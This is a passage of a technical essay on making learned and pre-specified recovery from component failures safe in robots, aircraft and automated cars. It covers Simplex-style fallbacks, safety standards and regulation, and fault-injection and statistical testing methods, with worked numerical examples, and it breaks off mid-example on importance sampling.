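Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters flying towards each other across a circle. The second controller was a set of neural networks from a collision-avoidance system intended mainly for two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. Anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-box Simplex, set to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet.

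Black-box Simplex also interfered less when there was no danger. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, so they could fly closer to their intended routes.

The decision module's check depends on an accurate model of the machine. In a separate robot simulation, Mehmood and colleagues allowed for unknown disturbances of up to 0.02 units in each component of speed per step, and the check took about 2 milliseconds. But the robots can accelerate at up to 1.5 units and each step lasts 0.3 seconds, so a robot that lost half its acceleration could miss its planned speed by 0.225 units in one step, about 11 times the allowance.

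*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends distinguishing between kinds of guarantee, such as a formal proof within a model, tolerance of disturbances up to a given size, and evidence from hardware tests. A proof that a controller tolerates small disturbances may therefore not cover a failed motor.

Black-box Simplex has an advantage over the original design after a fault because, once the system has diagnosed the fault, it can change the model and immediately check new plans for the damaged machine. But the module approved its stored plan for a healthy machine, so the proof no longer applies if the module can't find a plan that is safe for the damaged one. Designers could avoid this by requiring every plan to be safe both for the healthy machine and for each fault on their list, but the module would then reject more plans and need more computing time.

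Time for checking plans is already short in the larger tests. Mehmood and colleagues' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, a single processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would take about 16 seconds to check a one-minute plan, but the system chooses a new command every 2 seconds. With one processor per aircraft, the check would take about 1.1 seconds, which leaves little time to generate plans or to repeat the check for several faults.

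Lazarus and colleagues instead keep the recovery fixed and use learning to decide when to start it. A learned switch could avoid needless recoveries that a simple threshold would trigger. But the safety proof in Simplex depends on the switching decision being correct. If a neural network makes that decision, engineers must verify the network or add a conventional limit that the network can't override.

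### Where safety nets apply

Engineers can sometimes verify a neural network by checking its output for every possible input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues study this approach for aircraft collision avoidance in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They start with a large table that gives the correct advice, such as "strong left", for each combination of positions, headings or speeds. They train neural networks to reproduce the table, test them on every entry and store the entries the networks get wrong in a smaller table called a safety net. In flight, the system looks in the safety net first and uses a network only if the situation isn't there.

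The researchers built one system for horizontal manoeuvres and one for vertical ones:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the original table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and safety net together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined systems give the table's advice for every entry and run in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer. Christensen and colleagues compare the systems' sizes with the 4,096 MiB or more that a conventional table needs, but that figure is for a fuller version of the horizontal system. They also caution that a safety net for the complete aircraft standards would be much larger than theirs.

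For these reduced versions, a plain list with one byte per entry would take less memory, about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. It would give exactly the same advice, because the safety net rounds each situation to the nearest table entry and returns one piece of advice. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, so compression could still save memory there. The original tables use more memory because they store a score for each piece of advice and interpolate between entries, which the safety net doesn't do.

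The guarantee applies only to the table's entries. Between entries, the system relies on the nearest one being suitable. The method also needs a table that is complete, correct and small enough to check in full, so it suits decisions with a few inputs and a short list of possible outputs. It can't be used to control a seven-joint arm, because a grid of joint angles and speeds is far too large to check, but the arm's failure table is small enough to store without a network.

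A safety net also lacks Simplex's fallback controller and its check on where the machine is heading. If the table assumes an aircraft can turn at a certain rate but a jammed control surface prevents this, the system still gives the table's advice, which may be wrong.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets out how to design runtime assurance for aircraft. ASTM lists this second edition as active. It wrote the standard mainly for drones, but the standard may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. The standard calls the unverified part the complex function and the fallback the recovery function. A safety monitor chooses between them, a switch carries out the choice, and an input manager checks the data before the monitor and the recovery function use it.

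The complex function can be a human pilot instead of software. An appendix describes such a system on US Air Force F-16s. It takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control.

The standard requires designers to work out where the system provides protection. They find the set of conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour, and the set in which a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The coverage is the overlap:

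coverage = monitor coverage ∩ recovery coverage

Designers must ensure that the system operates only within this overlap. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that any gap requires another monitor or recovery function, or a ban on operating there. They add that the monitor, switch and recovery function need the level of assurance the complex function would need without them.

In the braking example, suppose the car's sensors can detect an obstacle 60 metres away. At 20 metres per second, healthy brakes can stop the car in 41.3 metres, but half-strength brakes need 74.7 metres. With half-strength brakes, the method's fallback can no longer stop the car in time when the monitor detects the obstacle. For the fallback to work after this fault, the car would have to drive at no more than 17.8 metres per second, even before allowing for the time to detect the fault.

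Several other requirements in ASTM's text bear on component failure:

- Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.
- Switching between controllers must not cause harmful jolts.
- Designers must ensure that the system detects and handles failures in the monitor, switch, input manager and recovery function.
- The recovery function's output must be ready when the monitor selects it.
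- If there are several recovery functions, the monitor needs a priority order for choosing among those that are working and suitable.

The standard recommends, but does not require, that a recovery function signal the monitor when it can't produce an output. It also recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing rapid switching between controllers. It does not cover the integration of hardware and software.

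Under the standard, designers start from all the conditions in which they expect the aircraft to operate, "nominal, or otherwise", which could include damage. The standard does not explicitly require them to recalculate coverage for each failed actuator. For a recovery from component failure, they would need to include the damaged aircraft in those conditions and repeat the calculation with the control it has left.

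## Choosing between pre-specified and learned recovery

Even with a verified fallback, designers have to decide which faults a learned recovery should handle. They can decide this separately for each row of the failure table. For example, a pre-specified response may suit a jammed wrist, while a learned one may suit a propeller that has lost an unknown part of its blade.

### The case for a written response

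Engineers can inspect a pre-specified response before the machine runs. If a rule makes a robot arm back out of a drawer when wrist friction rises, a reviewer can ask what happens if someone is standing behind the arm, and change the rule. A proof about a pre-specified controller also lists its assumptions, such as healthy brakes or a delay of less than one step. When a fault breaks one of them, engineers know which guarantee no longer holds.

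People nearby can learn what to expect from a pre-specified recovery. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), lists unexpected machine decisions and mismatched human expectations among the causes of hazardous behaviour, and describes them as especially relevant to machine learning. If a robot arm always freezes after a fault, a worker can safely pull a hand away. A learned policy might compensate for a jammed shoulder joint by swinging the elbow into the worker's space. But a rule helps bystanders only if they know about it. The drivers behind a remotely driven car, for example, have no reason to expect it to brake when it loses its radio link.

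After an accident, investigators of a pre-specified recovery system can find the rule the machine followed and the readings that triggered it. With a learned policy whose parameters are fixed, they can reproduce the output by feeding the recorded inputs through the same network, but they may not find out why it responded that way. Correcting the response means retraining, which can make other responses worse, as Arslan and Erkent found with a damaged robot arm. If the controller adapts during operation, investigators also need a record of its parameters at the time of the accident.

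Aviation authorities rely heavily on this kind of traceability. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes how the software standard DO-178 requires developers to document every stage of development, and reports that no recorded commercial crash resulted from a failure of software certified under it. That record gives little evidence about the safety of software that correctly follows wrong requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading, largely as its designers had specified.

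The main weakness of a pre-specified response is that its designers may not have foreseen the situation. Koopman concludes from the Cruise crash that engineers have to look beyond defects to "functional insufficiencies", ways a system can fall short even when it works as built.

A pre-specified recovery table can include a default response, such as braking and holding still, for causes that nobody foresaw. This works well for a machine that can stop safely almost anywhere. A quadcopter has no such default, so causes missing from its table are more dangerous.

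### The case for a learned response

Learned recovery is most attractive for failures that the pre-specified list doesn't cover. Khoshnazar and colleagues developed CAPABLE as an alternative to halting the robot. In simulation, it more than doubled the success rate when the locked joint was one that had never failed in training.

Both approaches can also handle partial damage. A policy trained on many severities can adjust its response between them, and a pre-specified formula for sharing work among actuators accepts any remaining strength between 0 and 1, without a separate entry for each level. But the formula needs an accurate estimate of that strength and a model of how the fault changes the machine. Some faults, such as a gearbox that slips only under load, may not fit the model. A policy that learns from commands and the movements that follow can sometimes respond without such a model.

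Learning has a clearer advantage when faults occur in combination. The plate-carrying arm had 30,240 possible double faults. A million simulated training runs, spread evenly, would cover each one about 33 times, and no team could match that coverage by hand. However, the arm experiments described earlier damaged one joint at a time, so they don't show how well training on double faults would work.

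The most serious objection to learned recovery is that nobody can predict how a policy will respond to a fault it has never encountered. In Marquis and Farhood's simulations, a small change to one network setting made the aircraft stray about seven times as far from its path under an unfamiliar fault pattern.

Engineers usually can't use a proof to choose between pre-specified and learned recovery. Levy and Perl explain that checking a property of a neural network exactly is an NP-complete problem, so with every known method, the computing time can grow explosively with the size of the network. They put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons.

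They propose using statistics instead of proof. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the system must handle. A tool called RoMA then makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the network's confidence in its most likely wrong answer for each copy. It fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how often the confidence would cross a set threshold. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs and averages the results.

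In a test on 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which are small enough to check exactly, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of the true values. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the confidence values don't always follow a normal distribution and that the estimates depend on how well the samples represent real use.

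A more basic problem for recovery is that the certificate covers only the inputs that the authority specified. Statistical certification can therefore support claims about listed faults, where written responses are already strong, but not about unlisted faults, where learning is supposed to help. RoMA also tests single classifications, but a recovery is a sequence of movements, and each error changes the situation in which the policy makes its next decision.

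Another option is to add a verified fallback, as in the Simplex architecture. The fallback limits the harm a bad learned response can do, but only if it still works on the damaged machine.

### A worked comparison

Hypothetical numbers show how these arguments combine. Suppose that engineers could measure how often each kind of recovery ends in harm, and that 90 percent of the faults that occur are on their list:

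| Recovery | Harm in listed faults | Harm in unlisted faults | Harm in all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-specified | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Learned | 4% | 15% | 5.1% |
| Each where it is better | 1% | 15% | 2.4% |

The last column weights the other two. For pre-specified recovery, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 percent. If the list covers a share c of faults, the two methods do equal harm when

c + 50 (1 − c) = 4c + 15 (1 − c)

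which gives c = 35/38, or about 92 percent. With better coverage than that, pre-specified recovery does less harm.

Coverage here is measured as a share of the faults that occur, not of the possible fault types. A list of ten entries could cover 95 percent of faults if those ten are the common ones, while a list of 1,000 could omit a frequent cause that the designers overlooked.

The ranking depends heavily on the figures for unlisted faults, which are the hardest to estimate. At 90 percent coverage, learned recovery does less harm overall only if it does harm in fewer than 23 percent of unlisted faults. A better default response could also reverse the result. If braking and holding position reduced the harm rate of pre-specified recovery in unlisted faults from 50 to 20 percent, its harm rate across all faults would fall to 2.9 percent. Adding a learned policy for unlisted faults would then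 lower that rate by at most half a percentage point.

The 2.4 percent in the last row also assumes that the machine always knows whether a fault is on the list. Let a be the share of listed faults that it wrongly sends to the learned policy, and b the share of unlisted faults that it wrongly sends to a written procedure. The first error raises harm from 1 to 4 percent, and the second raises it from 15 to 50 percent, so the total in percent is

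2.4 + 2.7 a + 3.5 b

| Listed faults sent to the learned policy | Unlisted faults sent to a written procedure | Harm in all faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 0% | 3.8% |
| 0% | 50% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 5.5% |

With the errors in the last row, the combination does more harm than learned recovery alone. Such errors are plausible if the diagnosis module can only choose among listed faults, because it will then match most unlisted faults to the entry that looks closest. To avoid this, the module needs a way to report that no listed fault fits.

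The formula may also underestimate the harm from these mistakes. The 50 percent figure covers written recovery from all unlisted faults, including those that trigger a cautious default. A procedure written for a different fault could do more damage. If it causes harm 80 percent of the time, sending half the unlisted faults to the wrong procedure raises the total to about 5.7 percent.

The table does not include false alarms. The earlier detection example had about 60 of them for every real fault. If one in 1,000 needless recoveries did harm, false alarms would add six harmful events for every 100 real faults, more than either method causes when responding to real faults. Designers therefore also need to compare the two methods on healthy machines.

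An overall average can also hide a poor response to a known danger. In the example, choosing learned recovery for everything lowers total harm but makes harm four times as likely in the faults engineers had foreseen. Ferreira and Fallahi's proposed method for car hardware avoids this trade-off. It compares designs on cost only if they meet every safety requirement, both before and after a fault.

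Designers could choose a recovery in the same way. Suppose they accept harm in at most 2 percent of listed faults and 20 percent of unlisted ones. Neither method alone meets both limits, but the combination does if it sends no more than about 14 percent of unlisted faults to a written procedure.

For a safety-critical function such as flight control, Levy and Perl give a far stricter limit of one failure in a billion hours. If a component fails once in 100,000 hours, at most one in 10,000 of those faults can be allowed to cause loss of the function. If every harmful outcome in the example were such a loss, even 2.4 percent would be 240 times too high. With either kind of recovery, designers would need spare hardware that keeps the function working after most faults.

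### Why task success can't fill in the table

Most robot studies report how often the robot finished its task, but completion rates can't replace the harm rates in the comparison. An arm that stops and holds its plate until someone arrives has failed the task but hurt no one. A benchmark that checks only the plate's final position would count it as a success if another arm crushed a person's fingers against the drawer front and then put the plate in the drawer. A rule that always brakes and holds still would score zero on that benchmark, although it might be the safest response available.

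Harm depends on what happens in both completed and failed tasks. If s is the share of tasks the robot completes, then

harm = s × (harm rate in completed tasks) + (1 − s) × (harm rate in failed tasks)

A success rate gives only s, so it can't show on its own whether a correction reduces total harm. With the third joint locked, for instance, CAPABLE raised success in simulation from about 25 to 59 percent. Suppose that, with or without the correction, completed tasks do harm 2 percent of the time and failed tasks 10 percent. The correction then lowers total harm from 8.0 to 5.3 percent. But the corrected arm may keep pushing where the uncorrected one would have stalled. If its failed tasks do harm 30 percent of the time, total harm rises from 8.0 to 13.5 percent.

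In their survey of robot manipulation, Kim and colleagues similarly count greater robustness as evidence of safety only when researchers tie it to fewer hazards, fewer unsafe states or less spreading of failures. They also separate formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence, so that readers don't mistake a good test result for a proof. In their view, benchmarks that measure ability are not enough to judge whether a robot works safely throughout a task, and robot manipulation has too few benchmarks designed for safety.

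Some flight experiments come closer to measuring harm. Suhas and colleagues, for example, judged quadcopter landings by the aircraft's motion at contact. Researchers working on robot arms could record contact forces, dropped loads and whether the arm ended in an acceptable state. They would then have to decide which outcomes to count as harmful, because dropping a knife can do more harm than dropping a sponge.

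### What approval bodies ask for

ISO 21448 offers car manufacturers voluntary guidance, while governments decide on approval. It covers hazards that arise when a system has no electrical or electronic faults but its specification or performance is inadequate, and it explicitly includes shortcomings of AI algorithms. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults.

Recovery from component failure involves both standards. ISO 26262 covers the failure itself, such as a dead brake motor. If the recovery software then runs correctly but makes a poor choice, ISO 21448 applies, whether the recovery is pre-specified or learned. A missing row in a rule table is an insufficient specification, and a network's poor response to an unfamiliar fault is insufficient performance.

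Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that could trigger such hazards, including foreseeable misuse, and judge whether the system's response is acceptable. If it isn't, they can modify the system, restrict where it operates or have it hand over control. They evaluate the remaining risk separately for known and unknown hazardous scenarios, so a good average across listed and unlisted faults would not be enough. They also keep watching for problems after release.

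The 2022 edition is still the published one. ISO lists it as due for revision and began studying a working draft of the second edition on 3 July 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning, but its specific rules are not yet final. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work together with them (Level 2). In November 2025, EASA proposed its first regulatory text on the subject. The proposal addresses AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal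 for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

Many learned recoveries use reinforcement learning, which EASA (2026) added to its concept paper in a proposed third issue, open for comment until 12 August 2026. In the same draft, EASA explores Level 3, or "advanced automation", in which the human user may be at a distance or absent. A drone that recovers from a rotor failure with nobody supervising it could fall under this level. The draft also includes symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, so some elaborate pre-specified recoveries might be covered too. Until EASA finishes these documents, manufacturers can use the drafts to prepare but can't treat them as settled requirements.

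On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted the UN's first general rules on automated driving (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), but the regulation for approving vehicles is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted and take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. A companion text, called a global technical regulation, leaves countries to bring its contents into their own law.

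These rules don't tell manufacturers which kind of recovery to use. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who heads safe-autonomy research at Warwick Manufacturing Group, calls the regulation technology neutral. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

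An earlier and narrower UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, requires the system to manage "all situations including failures", according to the text MarkLines reproduces. The system must also be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over.

The new texts cover the response to failures in more detail. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June proposal for the global technical regulation under which the documentation would describe how an automated driving feature responds to failures, including fallback operation, redundancy, the use of different kinds of systems and the removal of driving functions. A manufacturer can do this for a rule table by listing its rows. For a learned policy, it could describe the training faults, the permitted end conditions and the limits on the policy's commands, but not every response. The proposal also uses the term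 "mitigated risk condition", which avoids suggesting that the remaining risk is as low as possible.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which is draft guidance on the UN rules, describes a proposed revision that covers any failure in the system's ability to drive, including faults that give no warning signal but that a human driver would notice. A car that responds only to listed error codes would miss some of these faults.

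Manufacturers would also have to report some failures after vehicles go on sale. Under a proposal that GlobalAutoRegs dates to August 2026, these would include hardware failures that compromise a feature's ability to carry out the whole driving task. If manufacturers recorded which of these failures had been on their lists, the reports would gradually show what share of real failures the lists cover. The comparison between pre-specified and learned recovery depends on that share.

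## Testing recovery from rare failures

Component faults are too rare for engineers to test recovery by waiting for them to happen. If each machine has one fault per 10,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 machines running day and night would take more than three years to produce 3,000 faults. Engineers therefore cause faults on purpose, in simulation or on hardware, and observe the response, a method called fault injection.

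A thorough test programme starts by testing recovery from each fault on the list. Engineers then vary the moment the fault begins, combine faults, and try kinds of fault that they kept out of design and training. After that they search for the worst cases, estimate the risk and repeat some of the tests on hardware. In the calculations below, a recovery counts as a failure only if it ends in harm, even if the task is left unfinished.

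### Injecting each fault

Simulating the 840 single faults in the plate-carrying arm's failure table takes 14 hours at a minute each. Engineers have to decide where in the control loop to insert each fault. Supplying a finished diagnosis skips detection and diagnosis, so to include those steps in the test, they can weaken the motor or add an error to the sensor reading instead.

Driverless-car researchers inject faults at several levels. *FaultGene* (2026) uses a hardware-in-the-loop rig, in which real equipment runs in a loop with a simulation. It delays sensor data, shifts the assumed position and angle of sensors, and flips single bits in the processors' registers, so that the error spreads through later calculations.

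*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) inserts the fault at the point where the car decides what to do. The researchers record a learned driver's actions on a clear road, then replay them with an obstacle in the way, as if the car had failed to detect it. Every safety design in the comparison is therefore tested on the same mistake. However, the method doesn't simulate the cause of the mistake, so it can't test whether the car would detect a broken camera.

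*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that faults in the sensors that observe a car's surroundings have received comparatively little research. It offers an open-source toolkit that adds such faults to recorded driving data. Engineers can use the toolkit to test a detector, but not a complete recovery, because the car's response can't change what the sensors recorded next.

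Testing each component separately can also miss combined effects, a concern that *Argus* (2025) cites from earlier work on driverless cars. Suppose a car can tolerate a total delay of 0.15 seconds. A camera and a planner that are each 0.1 seconds late would pass separate tests, but their combined delay of 0.2 seconds exceeds the limit.

### Varying the moment of onset

A fault that is harmless at the start of a movement can be dangerous a second later. Suppose a joint starts 1.2 radians from a drawer front and turns towards it at 0.8 radians per second. It normally brakes at 2 radians per second squared over the last 0.16 radians, so the movement takes 1.7 seconds. If the motor drops to 40 percent of its strength, the joint can brake at only 0.8 radians per second squared. With 0.2 seconds to detect the fault, the distance it needs to stop is

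0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8² / (2 × 0.8) = 0.56 radians

The arm can stop in time if the fault begins in the first 0.8 seconds of the movement. During the remaining 0.9 seconds, the joint is too close to the drawer, and the arm hits the drawer front. This recovery would pass every test in which engineers injected the fault at the start of the movement, but fail about half of the tests in which they injected it at a random moment.

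At ten control steps a second, this movement has only 17 steps at which the fault can begin, so engineers can test them all. For longer actions, they can save the simulator's state at regular intervals during a fault-free run, then restart from each saved state with the fault active.

In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used similar restarts to study a task error. They took a simulated run in which a robot failed to stack one bowl on another, saved the state once a second and reran the task from each saved state. The robot succeeded from the first two states, which came before the error, and failed from all the later ones.

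### Covering every pair

Testing all 30,240 double faults in the arm's failure table would take three weeks at a minute each. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. The table contains 3,024 pairs of joint faults, each of which can occur in ten phases. Engineers can run each pair once and rotate the phases so that each individual fault still occurs in every phase. They can also vary the load and speed between runs without adding more runs. The full set takes about 50 hours.

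Testing a reduced set of cases works well if most failures depend on no more than two conditions. But if recovery fails only when the elbow and wrist jam together while the hand is inside the drawer, the reduced set has a one-in-ten chance of including that case, because it tests that pair of jams in just one of the ten phases. Engineers can test all ten phases for pairs of jams that are especially likely, such as those in two joints that share a power supply.

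### Keeping whole families of faults for the end

Engineers need held-out faults, which play no part in design or training, to test how a recovery responds to surprises. They should hold out whole families of faults, because a policy trained with an elbow locked at 20 and 40 degrees may only be interpolating when it copes with a lock at 30 degrees. Extra friction is a harder test, and closer to a real surprise, for a policy trained without any. Even moving a familiar type of fault to a new joint can make a large difference, as CAPABLE's lower success with a held-out joint showed.

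Held-out faults can also test pre-specified recovery. One team can write the failure table while another collects faults from maintenance records that the first team hasn't seen. Injecting those faults shows how well the default response works and how often the diagnosis module mistakes an unlisted fault for a listed one.

Once engineers change the design in response to a held-out fault, they can no longer use that fault to test how the system handles unexpected ones, so they need to hold several families of faults in reserve. Even then, the test covers only faults that someone has thought of or recorded.

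### Recovering from a robot's own mistakes

Researchers can also collect failures that robots produce on their own. For LIBERO-Recover, Liu and colleagues ran six learned models on 130 simulated tasks, with a healthy arm and no added disturbances, and recorded what went wrong. A vision-language model located the failure in each video, and the researchers checked its labels. This produced 2,178 scenes from which a robot has to recover and finish its task.

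The researchers then tested six models, most of which were versions of the models that had caused the failures. The table shows simple averages over the six models and four groups of tasks.

| Level | What the robot has to do | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat an action, such as a missed grasp | 33% |
| 2 | Adapt the action to an object that has moved | 22% |
| 3 | Restore an object to a usable state first | 14% |
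| 4 | Clear away something the task doesn't mention | 3% |

Two of the models average 87 and 97 percent on the standard version of these tasks, but only 18 and 23 percent on the recovery scenes. The scenes come from failures of similar models, which probably makes them harder for these models than random disturbances would be. In one group of tasks, two of the six models have identical scores at all four levels. This may be a copying error, so small differences between models mean little.

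Liu and colleagues found that the models did not reliably check whether an action had worked. In one run, a robot missed a bowl and then moved its empty gripper to a plate as if it were carrying the bowl. In another, a robot was told to open a drawer. It failed to do so but went on to make a placing motion near a plate.

A written rule could catch the first mistake, for example by checking whether the gripper has closed further than it could around a bowl. The same check would help after a component fault, because a weak motor can also leave the gripper empty.

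The models recovered less often when they carried out more movements between decisions, a number the researchers varied from 4 to 32. At 20 movements a second, a robot making 32 movements between decisions takes 1.6 seconds to respond to a new image. Giving the models earlier images as well as the current one helped somewhat, raising one model's average from 23.0 to 26.8 percent.

LIBERO-Recover does not test component faults, but engineers could adapt its method to do so. They would run a damaged arm, save the situations it gets into, and start each recovery test from one of those situations with the fault still active.

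### Adaptive stress testing

Random tests rarely hit on the unusual sequence of events that makes a good system fail. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences with reinforcement learning. An adversary chooses the disturbances in a simulation, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles, and earns a reward for causing a failure in a likely way. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the goal as

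maximise p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_T | s_T), with the run ending in a failure

Here s_t is the state of the simulation at step t, and p(x_t | s_t) is the probability of the disturbance x_t in that state. Without these probabilities, the search would find many useless failures. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into another at the last moment, and no controller can prevent that crash.

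The adversary's reward has three parts:

- At each step, it receives log p(x_t | s_t), which is closer to zero for likelier disturbances.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses an amount equal to the miss distance, which measures how close the system came to failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Two disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 contribute −2.3 and −4.6, which sum to −6.9, the logarithm of 0.001. The adversary uses the miss distance to identify harmless runs that came close to failure, so it can explore small changes to them. The bonus has to be large enough that an unlikely failure still scores higher than a likely run without one.

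Many simulators do not expose their internal state. With these, the adversary can choose the seeds of the random-number generator instead of the disturbances. The same seeds reproduce the same run, so engineers can replay every failure. To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices and tries promising branches more often while still exploring less-tried ones.

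They applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew, except that the pilots obeyed the system's instructions to climb or descend, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after later ones.

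The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. In one of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so one pilot began to climb from below the other. In some of the three-aircraft cases, the system issued commands for all three to climb at the same rate, because it coordinates aircraft only in pairs. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

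In a separate comparison, random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time. The 18 percent is the share of searches that found a near collision when an adversary had 2,000 attempts at each encounter, starting from situations likely to bring the aircraft close together, so it isn't an accident rate. In random simulations of nearly six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about one of every 5,700.

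The most likely failure may account for little of the total risk. If one failure sequence has a probability of one in a million, and 1,000 others have a probability of one in 100 million each, the others together are ten times as likely. A failure may still exist even if the search finds none.

The ACAS X tests used perfect sensors and included no component faults. To test recovery, engineers would also let the adversary choose the type of fault and when it starts. They would have to supply realistic fault rates, or the search might focus on failures that hardly ever occur.

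### How many faults to inject

Suppose that faults may cause harm at most once in 10 million hours, and that the machine has a fault once in 10,000 hours. The largest acceptable share of failed recoveries is then

10,000 / 10,000,000 = 1 in 1,000

If recovery failed exactly that often, the chance of n successful tests in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower, engineers need enough tests to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

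n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So they need about 3,000 injected faults without a failure. For other limits, dividing 3 by the acceptable failure rate gives nearly the same answer as the full formula. A good recovery can still fail this test by bad luck:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
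| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |

Engineers can allow one failure, but they then need about 4,740 tests. They have to choose this rule in advance, because extending the testing only after seeing a failure gives a bad recovery a second chance to pass.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 applies only if needless recoveries cause no harm. If false alarms cause half the permitted harm, recovery can fail in at most 1 of 2,000 real faults, and the number of tests needed doubles to about 6,000.

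The calculation also assumes that the injected faults are a random sample of those that occur in real use. If jams make up a tenth of real faults, they should make up about a tenth of the tests. A simulator without random variation gives the same result every time it repeats a test, so running the same 840 faults four times provides no more evidence than running them once.

The bound does not cover faults that nobody thought to inject. Suppose the test list covers 99 percent of real faults, and recovery fails in 0.1 percent of listed faults and half of unlisted ones. The overall rate is 0.6 percent, six times the limit, and more tests of the listed faults wouldn't lower it. If recovery failed in every unlisted fault, such faults would have to make up less than 1 in 1,000 of the total to keep the overall rate below the limit.

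To show that the list is this complete, engineers would have to observe about 3,000 more faults and find every one of them on the list. The faults would have to arise in operation, because engineers can't inject faults they don't know about. At one fault per 10,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours. Harmful events are even rarer. Cruise estimated one serious recurrence every 10 million to 100 million miles.

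### Importance sampling

When only a few kinds of fault cause most failures, random sampling wastes most of its tests on the others. In importance sampling, engineers inject the dangerous faults more often than they occur, then correct for this afterwards. Lee and colleagues note that researchers have used it to find rare events faster, though unlike adaptive stress testing, it does not exploit the step-by-step order of events.

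Let x describe a fault, including its type, severity and onset. Let p(x) be its probability in real use and q(x) its probability in the tests. If h(x) is 1 when the recovery fails and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated failure rate after n tests is

(1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Engineers weight each test by p/q, where p is the probability of the fault in operation and q is its probability in testing. If they inject a fault 500 times as often as it occurs in operation, each failure in those tests has a weight of 1/500.

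Suppose that 1 in 1,000 real faults begins as the hand enters the drawer, and recovery fails in 40 percent of these and no others. The true failure rate is 0.04 percent, so 1,000 random tests would probably produce no failures at all. If engineers instead put half of their 1,000 tests in that phase, they see about 200 failures, each with a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is

200 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0004

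or 0.04 percent, with a standard error of about 6 percent of that value. Random testing would need about 625,000 runs for the same precision.

A poor choice of q can make the result badly wrong. Suppose that 2 percent of real faults begin while the arm is turning at full speed, and that recovery also fails in a tenth of those. The true failure rate would then be 0.24 percent, more than twice the limit of 0.1 percent. Suppose also that the engineers thought this phase was harmless, so they gave it only one test in 10,000.

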